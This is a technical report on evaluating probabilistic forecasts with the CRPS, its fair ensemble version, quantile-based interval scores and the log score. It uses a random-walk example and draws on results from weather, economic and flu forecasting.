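# Scoring probabilistic forecasts with the CRPS and predictive likelihood, at one horizon and averaged over many

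## What a probabilistic forecast is and what a score must do

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for a quantity that nobody has observed yet, such as tomorrow's highest temperature, next quarter's inflation or the number of flu cases three weeks from now. A point forecast gives a single number for the same quantity and doesn't show how far off that number may be. Distributions are now common in official forecasting. *Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2018) mentions the Bank of England's inflation projections and the United Nations' population forecasts. Distributions are harder to grade than point forecasts because the forecast is a whole distribution but the outcome is a single number. The two most widely used measures are the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far the forecast's probability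 lies from the outcome, and the predictive likelihood, which is the probability density that the forecast placed on the outcome.

### The predictive distribution

The distribution a forecaster issues is the *predictive distribution*. Its distribution function $F$ gives the probability $F(x)$ that the quantity will be at most $x$, so $F$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ increases. Where $F$ is smooth, its slope is the density $f$, and the area under $f$ between two values is the probability that the quantity falls between them. A density has units, such as "per degree", and can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. Some forecasts have no ordinary density. For example, a rainfall forecast usually gives exactly zero rain a positive probability, so $F$ jumps at zero.

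A forecaster may give a probabilistic forecast as a formula, such as a normal distribution with a stated mean and variance. Often the forecaster has only simulated draws. A weather service, for example, runs its numerical model from several slightly different starting points and treats each run as one draw from the predictive distribution. Meteorologists call the set of runs an ensemble. Other forecasters give a few quantiles, which are values that the quantity will fall below with stated probabilities. The 5% and 95% quantiles together form a central 90% prediction interval.

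A forecaster issues a forecast at time $t$, the *origin*, for a quantity $h$ steps ahead, where $h$ is the *horizon*. The value observed later is the *outcome*, written $y_{t+h}$, or $y$ where the timing is obvious. A forecaster may issue a separate predictive distribution from the same origin for each horizon $1, \dots, H$.

A random walk is the simplest case in which the horizon makes a real difference, and it will serve as the example throughout. Each new value is the old one plus a random step,

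$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \varepsilon_{t+1},$$

where the steps are independent and each has a standard normal distribution. After $h$ steps the series has moved by the sum of $h$ such steps. That sum is normal with mean 0 and variance $h$, so the true distribution of $y_{t+h}$, for someone standing at $t$, is normal around the last value $y_t$ with variance $h$. The 90% interval reaches 1.64 either side of $y_t$ at one step, 3.29 at four steps and 6.58 at sixteen.

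The *ideal forecast* is exactly this distribution, the true distribution of the outcome given the information available at the origin. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) defines an ideal forecast relative to a set of information, so a forecaster who knows less can still issue the ideal forecast for what she knows. Even the ideal forecast is uncertain. In the random walk, nobody can know the next step, so no amount of skill narrows the one-step interval below what the spread of the steps allows.

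### Why one outcome settles nothing

Suppose the walk stands at 10, and the ideal forecaster gives a normal distribution with mean 10 and variance 4 for the value four steps ahead. A rival gives a normal distribution with mean 13 and standard deviation 0.1. The outcome is 13. The rival looks very accurate in this one case, although he put about 95% of his probability on a range that had a true chance of under 3%. The single outcome can't reveal his error, because 13 is a possible draw from either distribution. If the exercise were repeated a hundred times, he would be badly wrong in nearly all of them.

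For this reason evaluators average. They collect $n$ forecasts with their outcomes, compute a score $S(F_i, y_i)$ for each, and compare forecasters on

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(F_i, y_i).$$

JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, points out that more pairs make the result more reliable, though pooling unlike cases can hide where a forecaster does badly. Forecasters being compared must also be scored on the same cases. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that scores from different sets of cases mix skill with how predictable the cases were. In the random walk, for example, an ideal forecaster working nine steps ahead will have a worse average score than an ideal one working one step ahead.

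Choosing the cases by their outcomes is even worse. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who knew the true distribution each time with an "extremist" who shifted that distribution up by 2.5. Over all the cases, the mean absolute error of their point forecasts was 0.64 for the first forecaster and 2.51 for the extremist. When only the outcomes above 1.64 were kept, roughly the largest 5%, the extremist did better, with an error of 1.16 against 1.35. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma: anyone who grades forecasters only on the crashes and storms that happened will end up praising whoever always predicts them. Choosing cases by the forecast instead of the outcome avoids the problem.

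### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, over many cases, her stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 90% of outcomes fall inside her 90% intervals, and about half fall below her medians. The usual check computes $F(y)$ for every case, which is the probability the forecast gave to values no higher than the outcome $y$. If the forecasts are ideal and continuous, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near both ends suggests that the forecast distributions are too narrow, and too many in the middle suggests that they are too wide.

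*Sharpness* is the narrowness of the predictive distribution. It is measured without reference to outcomes, so it can't show on its own whether a forecast is any good. Suppose a forecaster predicts a random walk with unit-variance steps but uses variance 1 at every horizon. Her four-step "90%" intervals are half as wide as the ideal ones and contain the outcome only about 59% of the time.

Calibration alone is not enough either. The standard counterexample is the climatological forecast, which ignores current conditions and always issues the long-run distribution of the quantity. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated such a forecaster in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew $\mu$ from a standard normal distribution to represent the current state of the weather, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$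 and variance 1. The ideal forecaster saw $\mu$ and issued the true distribution, while the climatological forecaster always issued a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. Two other forecasters saw $\mu$ but issued distorted distributions. The "unfocused" forecaster gave half the weight to the true distribution and half to a copy shifted by one unit, up or down at random. "Hamill's" forecaster, named after the meteorologist who proposed it, picked at random among a distribution that was too high, one that was too low and one that was too wide.

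| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Average width of that interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 |

All four also produced nearly flat histograms of $F(y)$, so the calibration check does not distinguish the ideal forecaster from one who ignores current conditions, or from one whose every forecast is wrong. The widths of the forecasts do, at least in this example.

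The random walk has no climatology, because its spread grows without limit, but we can make the same comparison using a forecaster whose data arrive one step late. She knows $y_{t-1}$ but not $y_t$, so her best forecast for $h$ steps ahead is normal with mean $y_{t-1}$ and variance $h+1$. She is perfectly calibrated, but at one step ahead her variance is 2, while the ideal forecast's is 1. These variances give exactly the widths in the first and last rows of the table. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (2025) states more generally that extra information cannot make forecasts less sharp on average if they are calibrated in a strong sense, meaning that the outcome follows the issued distribution whenever the forecaster issues it.

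Gneiting and colleagues therefore proposed that forecasters should maximise sharpness subject to calibration. This is a reasonable goal but an unreliable way to rank forecasters. They constructed forecasts that pass checks for the weaker, testable kinds of calibration, yet have a smaller total variance than the true distributions. Choosing the narrowest forecast that passes can therefore rank a wrong forecast above the ideal one. The principle also doesn't specify how much miscalibration to accept for a gain in sharpness, which matters because all real forecasters are miscalibrated to some degree.

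### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule handles both properties at once by turning each forecast and outcome into a single number. Almost any formula would do that much. The requirement that separates usable formulas from the rest is *propriety*. Treat the score as a penalty, so that lower is better, and let $G$ be the distribution that generates the outcome. The rule $S$ is *proper* if

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}\,[S(G, Y)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}\,[S(F, Y)]$$

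for every $F$ and $G$ in the class of distributions under consideration. In words: when outcomes come from $G$, no forecast has a better expected score than $G$ itself. The rule is *strictly proper* if every other forecast does worse. The gap between the two sides is the *excess score* of $F$, the part of the penalty that better forecasting could remove.

The inequality also covers honesty. Put the forecaster's own belief in place of $G$, and it tells her that she can expect no gain from reporting anything else. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier was the first to look for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", in 1950. His answer for yes-or-no events was the squared gap between the stated probability $p$ and the result, coded as 1 or 0. If the forecaster believes the probability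 is $q$, her expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

She controls only the first term, and it vanishes when she reports $p = q$.

The sign of a score is a convention that differs between papers. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, to be made as large as possible. Waghmare and Ziegel note that most of the more recent literature treats them as penalties, and this report does the same from here on. A higher predictive likelihood is better, since it means the forecast gave the outcome a higher density, so the corresponding penalty is its negative natural logarithm, called the *log score*.

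Improper scores can look sensible. For example, a score meant to penalize both misses and vagueness might add the squared error of the forecast mean to the forecast variance. On the random walk, the ideal $h$-step forecast then has an expected penalty of $2h$, with $h$ from the squared error and $h$ from the variance. A forecaster who reports the same mean but falsely claims to be certain of it has an expected penalty of only $h$. Gneiting and Raftery discuss this score, which statisticians had proposed as a criterion for choosing between models.

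They also show the effect of an improper score on real data, using 16,015 forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest, made 48 hours ahead with an ensemble of five model runs. The runs were too close together, with a typical spread of only 2.13 millibars when the root-mean-square error of their average was 3.30. Gneiting and Raftery centred a normal distribution on the average of the runs, multiplied the spread by a factor $r$, and looked for the $r$ with the best average score. Because the original spread was too small, $r$ should be above 1. Four proper scores were best at values between 1.62 and 2.41. The raw predictive likelihood, which is improper unless its logarithm is taken before averaging, was best at $r = 0.05$. That would shrink the already narrow spread to a twentieth of its size. A forecaster raises her expected raw density by moving probability towards the peak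 of what she believes, so she does best by putting nearly all of it there.

Organisers of public competitions have made the same kind of mistake. In FluSight, the influenza forecasting contest of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, teams spread probability over bins. The organisers reasonably wanted to credit near misses, so they scored each forecast by the logarithm of the total probability in the observed bin and its neighbours on either side (higher is better). Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, shows that this score can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. For example, a forecaster might believe that the season will peak in week 3, 4 or 5, with a probability of one third each. If one neighbouring week on each side counts, reporting this belief gives her an expected score of −0.270. If she instead claims to be certain of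 week 4, she scores 0, the best possible score, whichever of the three weeks turns out to be the peak.

Bracher then altered the actual 2016/17 forecasts of a strong team from Los Alamos National Laboratory to exploit the rule. The average score rose for all seven quantities in the contest. For flu levels one week ahead, it rose from −0.30 to −0.19, although the altered distributions were full of spikes and gaps and would have been useless to health officials. Bracher doubts that anyone gamed the contest on purpose, but teams routinely tune their models to the score that will be used to judge them, and they can exploit the loophole this way without realising it. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) reports that the contest used this score until its 2018/19 edition. It adds that even the ordinary log score is no longer proper once organisers set a minimum value for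 it, as FluSight did at −10.

The CRPS and the log score are both strictly proper (the CRPS for distributions with a finite mean, the log score for those with a density). In the simulation with the four forecasters, both ranked the ideal one first and the climatological one last, although the calibration check had shown no difference between them. But propriety only guarantees that the ideal forecast has the best expected score. It does not determine the order of the others, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. The two scores already disagreed on the pressure forecasts, where the best factor $r$ was 1.62 by the CRPS and 2.41 by the log score.

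So besides knowing that both scores are proper, we need to know what each one measures, how they relate to the errors of point forecasts, such as the root-mean-square error, and when they rank two forecasters in opposite order. We also need to know what an average over horizons means, since even the ideal forecast of a random walk is four times as spread out at sixteen steps as at one.

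## The CRPS: distance between the forecast and the outcome

The CRPS compares the forecast's distribution function $F$ with a step function that is 0 below the outcome $y$ and jumps to 1 at $y$, which is the curve the forecaster would have drawn had she known the outcome. The score squares the vertical gap between the curves at each point and integrates the result. It is usually credited to Matheson and Winkler (1976), who extended scoring rules from lists of separate events to continuous quantities in *Scoring Rules for Continuous Probability Distributions*. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2024) call it the most commonly used score for forecasts of real-valued outcomes in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*.

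There are three ways to write the score. They always give the same number, but each makes a different property easy to see.

### A Brier score at every threshold

The definition is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}\bigr)^2\,dx,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x\ge y\}$ is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives three equally likely values, 1, 2 and 4, and the outcome is 3. Her $F$ equals 1/3 between 1 and 2, and 2/3 between 2 and 4. From 1 to 2 the gap is 1/3, and its square is 1/9. From 2 to 3 the gap is 2/3, with square 4/9. From 3 to 4 the step has already reached 1, so the gap is 1/3 again. Each stretch is one unit wide, so the score is 6/9, or 0.667.

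At any threshold $x$, $F(x)$ is the forecaster's probability that the outcome will be at most $x$. The squared gap is the Brier score of that probability, so the CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds. The name comes from the "ranked probability score" that meteorologists already had, which sums Brier scores over a finite list of ordered categories. The continuous version replaces the sum with an integral.

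Strict propriety follows from the Brier score too, whose expected value is $(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$ for a stated probability $p$ and a true probability $q$. Put $F(x)$ for $p$ and the true $G(x)$ for $q$, then integrate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}\,[\mathrm{CRPS}(F,Y)]=\int (F(x)-G(x))^2\,dx+\int G(x)\,(1-G(x))\,dx.$$

The first integral is the excess score, which is zero only when $F$ and $G$ are the same distribution. The second is the expected score of the ideal forecast, and no forecast can have a lower one. This second integral is finite only if $G$ has a finite mean. If outcomes follow a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are too heavy for a mean to exist, every forecast has an infinite expected CRPS, so expected scores can't rank forecasts.

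The gap between the curves is a pure number and $dx$ has the units of the data, so the CRPS of a temperature forecast is in degrees. The definition uses $F$, not the density $f$, so it also works when no density exists. For example, a rainfall forecast might give a 60% chance of no rain and spread the other 40% over an exponential distribution with mean 5 mm. If the day stays dry, the score is $\int_0^\infty (0.4\,e^{-x/5})^2\,dx = 0.4$ mm.

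The CRPS can also count some thresholds more than others. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the Python package scoringrules, describes a threshold-weighted CRPS, which multiplies the squared gap by a weight $w(x)$ before integrating. This can emphasise extremes without creating the forecaster's dilemma, because every case stays in the average and the weight depends only on the threshold. In the three-value example, counting only thresholds above 2 gives 4/9 + 1/9, or 0.556.

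Nobody observes $G$, so we can't directly split a real average score into an excess and an unavoidable part. Meteorologists have long wanted a split of this kind, and Hersbach proposed one for ensembles in 2000. It has one component for reliability (meteorologists' word for calibration) and one for resolution, which reflects how well the forecasts distinguish between situations. Leutbecher (2016), in *Ensemble Verification II*, a course handout from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), warns that these components don't average across samples as the CRPS does. Averaging the components for the two halves of a year doesn't give the components for the whole year. Arnold and colleagues propose a newer split into miscalibration, discrimination ability and the uncertainty of the outcomes.

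### Distance to the outcome, less half the spread

Let $X$ and $X'$ be two independent draws from the forecast. If $F$ has a finite mean, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\mathbb{E}|X-y|-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

This holds because the expected distance between two numbers is the integral, over all thresholds $x$, of the probability that $x$ lies between them. A threshold below $y$ lies between $X$ and $y$ with probability $F(x)$, and one above $y$ does so with probability $1-F(x)$. Any threshold lies between the two draws with probability $2F(x)(1-F(x))$. The formula subtracts half of this second probability from the first, which leaves $F-F(1-F)=F^2$ below $y$ and $(1-F)-F(1-F)=(1-F)^2$ above it, the squared gaps from the definition.

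In the example, the values 1, 2 and 4 are 2, 1 and 1 away from the outcome, an average distance of 1.333. Two independent draws from the forecast also differ by 1.333 on average, including cases where both draws are the same value. The score is the first average minus half the second, $1.333-0.667=0.667$, as before.

The first term alone is a natural measure of how far the forecast's probability lies from the outcome, but it is improper, because a forecaster would do best by putting all her probability on her median. The second term rewards spread by just enough that she does best by reporting her actual uncertainty. For example, if the outcome is normally distributed and she gets the mean right, the factor ½ makes the true standard deviation her best report, whereas a factor of 0.6 would make it 1.6 times the true value.

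For a point forecast, the second term is zero, so the CRPS reduces to the absolute error. The same formula applied to vectors instead of numbers gives the energy score, which can evaluate forecasts of a whole path of outcomes.

### Pinball loss at every quantile level

Write $q_\tau$ for the forecast's quantile at level $\tau$, such as the median at $\tau=0.5$. The pinball loss of that quantile is

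$$\rho_\tau(q_\tau,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-q_\tau) & \text{if } y\ge q_\tau,\\ (1-\tau)\,(q_\tau-y) & \text{if } y<q_\tau.\end{cases}$$

At the 90% level, the loss per unit of distance is 0.9 when the outcome is above the quantile and 0.1 when it is below. Raising $q_\tau$ slightly reduces the loss by $\tau$ per unit if the outcome is above $q_\tau$ and increases it by $1-\tau$ per unit if the outcome is below. These changes cancel on average when the outcome has probability $\tau$ of being below $q_\tau$, so the true quantile has the lowest expected loss.

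The CRPS is twice the average pinball loss over all levels:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=2\int_0^1\rho_\tau(q_\tau,y)\,d\tau.$$

This comes from slicing the region between the two curves horizontally instead of vertically. At height $\tau$ the curves are $|q_\tau-y|$ apart. Because $F^2=\int_0^F 2\tau\,d\tau$, the squaring becomes a weight on each slice, equal to $2\tau$ to the left of $y$ and $2(1-\tau)$ to the right. In the example, the levels up to 1/3 have quantile 1 and contribute 2/9. The levels from 1/3 to 2/3 have quantile 2 and contribute 3/9. The remaining levels have quantile 4 and contribute 1/9, so the total is again 6/9.

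This form shows which parts of a forecast add most to the score. If the upper quantiles are too low, the losses at the high levels will be large. The form is also the basis for scoring forecasts that consist only of quantiles. Conventions differ over the factor 2. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* puts it inside the quantile score, while the *Ensemble forecasts* page of the scoringrules documentation prints the integral without it, which gives half the CRPS.

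### The formula for a normal forecast

For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the distance form gives an exact formula. The difference $X-X'$ is normal with variance $2\sigma^2$, so half its mean absolute value is $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$. Working out $\mathbb{E}|X-y|$ in the same way gives

$$\mathrm{CRPS}=\sigma\left[z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\frac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right],\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma},$$

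where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the standard normal distribution function and density. With $\sigma=1$ the values are:

| Distance of the outcome from the mean, $z$ | CRPS |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.234 |
| 1 | 0.602 |
| 3 | 2.437 |
| 6 | 5.436 |

Even an outcome exactly at the centre of the forecast has a score above zero, because the forecast also assigns probability to other values. Far from the centre, each further unit of distance adds almost exactly one unit to the score.

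If the forecast is ideal, the outcome is just another draw from it. Then $\mathbb{E}|X-Y|$ equals $\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$, and the expected CRPS is half that distance, which for the normal distribution is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\approx 0.564\,\sigma.$$

In the random walk, $\sigma=\sqrt h$, so even the ideal forecaster's expected score grows with the horizon.

In the previous section's example, the walk stood at 10 and the ideal four-step forecast had mean 10 and standard deviation 2, while a rival forecast a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The outcome was 13, so the rival scored 0.02 and the ideal forecaster scored 1.99. But the rival's expected score over all possible outcomes is 3.06, compared with 1.13 for the ideal forecaster.

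The forecaster whose data arrive one step late is perfectly calibrated, but her one-step forecast has variance 2 instead of 1. This lack of sharpness raises her expected CRPS to 0.798, against 0.564 for the ideal forecast. The forecaster who uses variance 1 at every horizon is too sharp at four steps. Her intervals there are half the correct width, but her expected CRPS is 1.22, only 8% above the ideal 1.13.

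Exact formulas like this were once scarce. Gneiting and Raftery wrote in 2005 that the lack of such formulas had hampered use of the CRPS, and that analysts had proposed numerical integration instead. The R package by Jordan and colleagues now has formulas for more than a dozen families of distributions, including Student's $t$, the gamma, the log-normal and the Poisson.

### Scoring an ensemble

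When a forecast comes as a set of draws $x_1,\dots,x_M$, the obvious approach treats them as the whole forecast, each with probability $1/M$, as in the example with 1, 2 and 4. This gives the plain estimate:

$$\frac1M\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|,$$

where $i$ and $j$ each run over all the draws.

The double sum needs $M^2$ comparisons, which is slow for the thousands of draws a simulation can produce. Jordan and colleagues use an equivalent formula on the sorted draws, which takes on the order of $M\log M$ steps.

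The plain estimate is exactly right if the draws are the forecast. If they are a sample from some underlying distribution $F$, and we want to score $F$, the estimate is too high on average. Of the $M^2$ pairs in the double sum, $M$ pair a draw with itself and have distance zero. The average distance between draws therefore comes out too small by a factor of $1-1/M$, and too little is subtracted. For independent draws,

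$$\mathbb{E}[\text{plain estimate}]=\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)+\frac{1}{2M}\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|.$$

Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*, derive this result. For the ideal forecast, the expected CRPS is itself $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|X-X'|$, so the expected plain estimate is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X-X'|\left(1+\frac1M\right),\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\left(1+\frac1M\right)\text{ for a normal forecast.}$$

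The inflation is 25% with four draws, 10% with ten and 2% with fifty, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two forecasts. Suppose the outcome is standard normal. Four draws from the ideal forecast have an expected plain score of 0.705. Fifty draws from a forecast with twice the correct standard deviation have an expected score of 0.678, so the worse forecast gets the better score because its ensemble is larger.

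The remedy is to average only over pairs of different draws, which means dividing by $M(M-1)$ in place of $M^2$:

$$\frac1M\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|.$$

For the draws 1, 2 and 4, the double sum is 12. The plain estimate subtracts $12/18$ from 1.333 and gives 0.667. The corrected one subtracts $12/12$ and gives 0.333, so with only three draws the correction halves the score.

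Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, calls a score *fair* if its expected value is best when the draws come from the same distribution as the outcome. The corrected estimate is fair for independent draws, and most authors now call it the fair CRPS. The plain estimate is unfair because it subtracts too little for spread, so it favours forecasts that are too narrow, even when all the ensembles are the same size. For a normal outcome with standard deviation 1, Ferro found that the best standard deviation to draw from under the plain estimate was 0.38 with two draws, 0.63 with four and 0.79 with eight.

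The correction doesn't always matter. Ferro compared two systems for forecasting seasonal rainfall. Using the fair version lowered the score from 51 to 49 mm per month for ECMWF and from 42 to 39 for Météo-France, the French weather service. Their ranking stayed the same, and the standard errors, 8.8 and 6.5, were much larger than the corrections.

### When to use the fair version

Whether to use the fair CRPS depends on what is being graded. A climate modelling group with three runs wants to know whether its model is good, and the number of runs reflects its computing budget. Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues (2026) therefore use the fair CRPS as the main probabilistic score in *ClimateBench v2.0*, a benchmark for climate models. They ask for at least three runs per model and ideally ten.

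Anyone acting on the forecast has only the draws the forecaster issued, so the scoringrules package uses the plain estimate by default. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes a machine-learned global weather model, also uses the plain estimate, partly because this estimate reflects the skill that users would actually receive. It notes that the two estimates differ little at around 50 draws.

Another option is to make the ensembles the same size. *Dynamical-Model-Informed Stochastic Flow Matching for Global Probabilistic Subseasonal Forecasting* (2026) compares a system that generates 90 draws with one that has only four by repeatedly scoring random sets of four from the 90. This removes the larger ensemble's advantage, but with four draws the plain estimate still gives considerably better scores to narrow forecasts from either system.

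The fair version requires the draws to be independent, given the information at the origin. Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods*, studies a case where they are not. Weather services often correct an ensemble after running it, for example by moving each draw towards or away from the ensemble average, which makes every corrected draw depend on all the others. Roberts started from an idealised ensemble that was already reliable and derived the correction with the best expected fair CRPS. By his formula, with ten draws and equal variances for the predictable and unpredictable parts of the weather, this correction stretches the draws' deviations from their average by 23%, which makes the forecast worse even though the score improves. *WeatherNext 3* also avoids the fair version because its draws are not independent and identically distributed,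 as its ensemble combines several separately trained models.

Very small ensembles cause a further problem, because with two draws the fair CRPS is zero whenever the outcome lies between them, however far apart they are. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) points out that, more generally, if all draws but one equal the outcome, the last can be anywhere without raising the score. This matters most when developers train a model to minimise the score, because training can lead to such ensembles. The paper describes an "almost fair" score, a weighted average of the fair and plain versions, which restores a small penalty on the stray draw.

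With a single draw, the fair formula divides zero by zero. Watson-Parris and colleagues treat the score as undefined. *Stress-Testing Dynamical and Generative Downscaling Using Subseasonal Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2026) uses the fair CRPS for larger ensembles but drops the second term for a single run, which leaves the absolute error. The absolute error is a sensible score for a point forecast but not a fair one for a random draw. If the outcome is standard normal, reporting the median gives an expected absolute error of 0.798, while reporting a single draw from the true distribution gives 1.128.

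### Forecasts given as quantiles

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalisations as 23 quantiles, which form a median and 11 central intervals. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* explains how to score them. For a central interval from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the outcome with probability $1-\alpha$, the *interval score* is

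$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha=(u-l)+\frac2\alpha\,\max(l-y,\,0)+\frac2\alpha\,\max(y-u,\,0).$$

The interval score is the interval's width plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside. The penalty is $2/\alpha$ times the distance from the outcome to the nearest endpoint, and for a 90% interval $2/\alpha$ is 20. For the random walk at 10, the ideal four-step interval runs from 6.71 to 13.29. An outcome of 12 falls inside, so the score is the width, 6.58. An outcome of 15 falls 1.71 above the interval, so the score is $6.58+20\times1.71$, or 40.8.

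The *weighted interval score* (WIS) combines $K$ such intervals with the median $m$:

$$\mathrm{WIS}=\frac{1}{K+\frac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m|+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

With these weights, the WIS is exactly twice the average pinball loss over the $2K+1$ quantiles. It is the quantile form of the CRPS with the integral replaced by a finite grid of levels. It is more useful than a plain average of pinball losses because it separates the penalty for wide intervals from the penalty for outcomes that fall outside them. In the 2016/17 season of the FluSight contest, for example, two models issued one-week-ahead forecasts of similar sharpness, but one had an average WIS of 0.25 percentage points and the other 0.35. The difference came from outcomes that fell outside the second model's intervals.

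Machine-learning researchers more often report the *weighted quantile loss*. For each level they add up twice the pinball loss over all forecasts and divide by the sum of the absolute outcomes, then average over the levels:

$$\mathrm{WQL}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{2\sum_i\rho_{\tau_\ell}(q_{i,\tau_\ell},\,y_i)}{\sum_i|y_i|}.$$

The numerator approximates the total CRPS, and the division removes the units. "Weighted" here refers to this scaling, while in the WIS it refers to the weights on the intervals. The scaling works poorly for quantities that fluctuate around zero, because the denominator is then only weakly related to the typical size of an error.

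A common grid for the weighted quantile loss has nine levels, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Any such grid changes the size of the score. For an ideal standard normal forecast, the exact expected CRPS is 0.564. Twice the average pinball loss is 0.617 on the nine levels, which leave out the extreme quantiles where losses are small, and 0.503 on the Forecast Hub's 23 levels, which include extra levels near 0 and 1. Scores from different grids are therefore not comparable, but a fine grid can rank forecasters much as the CRPS does. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* found almost perfect agreement between the CRPS and the WIS on 23 levels across 26 FluSight models.

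The nine-level grid also leaves out everything beyond the 10% and 90% quantiles. Suppose the truth is standard normal, and a forecaster reports it correctly in the middle but moves the outer 10% of probability on each side onto the 10% and 90% quantiles. Her forecast then gives zero probability to outcomes more than 1.28 from the centre, although a fifth of outcomes will fall there. All nine quantiles are still correct, so her score equals the ideal forecaster's on every outcome. The average pinball loss on a fixed grid is therefore proper but not strictly proper for the whole distribution.

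Under the full CRPS, her error raises her expected score only slightly, from 0.564 to 0.569, or less than 1%. Adding levels to the grid therefore recovers the CRPS's sensitivity to the tails, which is small. Organisers who care about rare outcomes can choose more extreme levels to give the tails more weight than the CRPS does. The M5 competition, a 2020 contest in forecasting retail sales, also used nine levels, but its outermost ones were 0.5% and 99.5%.

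## Predictive likelihood: the density placed on the outcome

The predictive likelihood is $f(y)$, the height of the forecast's density curve at the outcome, and the log score is the penalty derived from it:

$$\mathrm{LogS}(F,y)=-\log f(y).$$

I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952, and meteorologists often call it the ignorance score. Fitting a model by maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters with the lowest total log score on the data.

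The difference between two forecasters' log scores is the log of the ratio of their densities. If one forecaster's score is lower than another's by $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, she gave the outcome twice the density the other did. If her average score over many cases is lower by $d$, the geometric mean of her densities is $e^d$ times the other's.

### Spread and surprise

For a normal forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the log score is

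$$\mathrm{LogS}=\underbrace{\log\sigma+\tfrac12\log 2\pi}_{\text{spread}}+\underbrace{\frac{z^2}{2}}_{\text{surprise}},\qquad z=\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

The spread term depends only on the forecast and is larger for wide distributions. The surprise term depends on how many standard deviations separate the outcome from the mean. With $\sigma=1$ the spread term is 0.919, and the scores are:

| Distance of the outcome from the mean, $z$ | Surprise term | Log score |
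|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.919 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.419 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 5.419 |
| 6 | 18 | 18.919 |

Doubling $\sigma$ in a normal forecast raises the $\log \sigma$ term of the negative log likelihood by 0.693 and cuts the squared-error term to a quarter. The wider forecast scores better whenever the outcome is more than 1.36 of the original standard deviations from the mean.

In the running example, the outcome was 13. The ideal forecast, with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, gave that outcome a density of 0.065 and scored 2.74. The rival forecast, with mean 13 and standard deviation 0.1, gave it a density of 3.99 and scored −1.38. But over all possible outcomes, the ideal forecast's expected score is 2.11 and the rival's is about 649, because most outcomes are dozens of the rival's standard deviations from 13.

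Because the surprise term grows with the square of the distance, a few outcomes can decide a comparison. *Stochastic Volatility-in-mean VARs with Time-Varying Skewness* (Ferreira, Mumtaz and Skoblar, 2025) compares a model of the US economy that allows skewed shocks with one that does not, using a version of the log score that gives extra weight to the tails. On output growth between 1975 and 2023, the skewed model fell behind by a total of 4,577 in the paper's units, of which 4,530 came from the quarters from early 2020 to mid-2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. For the UK, the same quarters account for 4,710 of a total deficit of 4,782. The totals therefore contain almost no information about how the two models compare in ordinary times.

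### The excess score is a Kullback–Leibler divergence

If outcomes come from a distribution $G$ with density $g$, the expected log score of a forecast $F$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim G}[-\log f(Y)]=-\int g(x)\log g(x)\,dx+\int g(x)\log\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\,dx.$$

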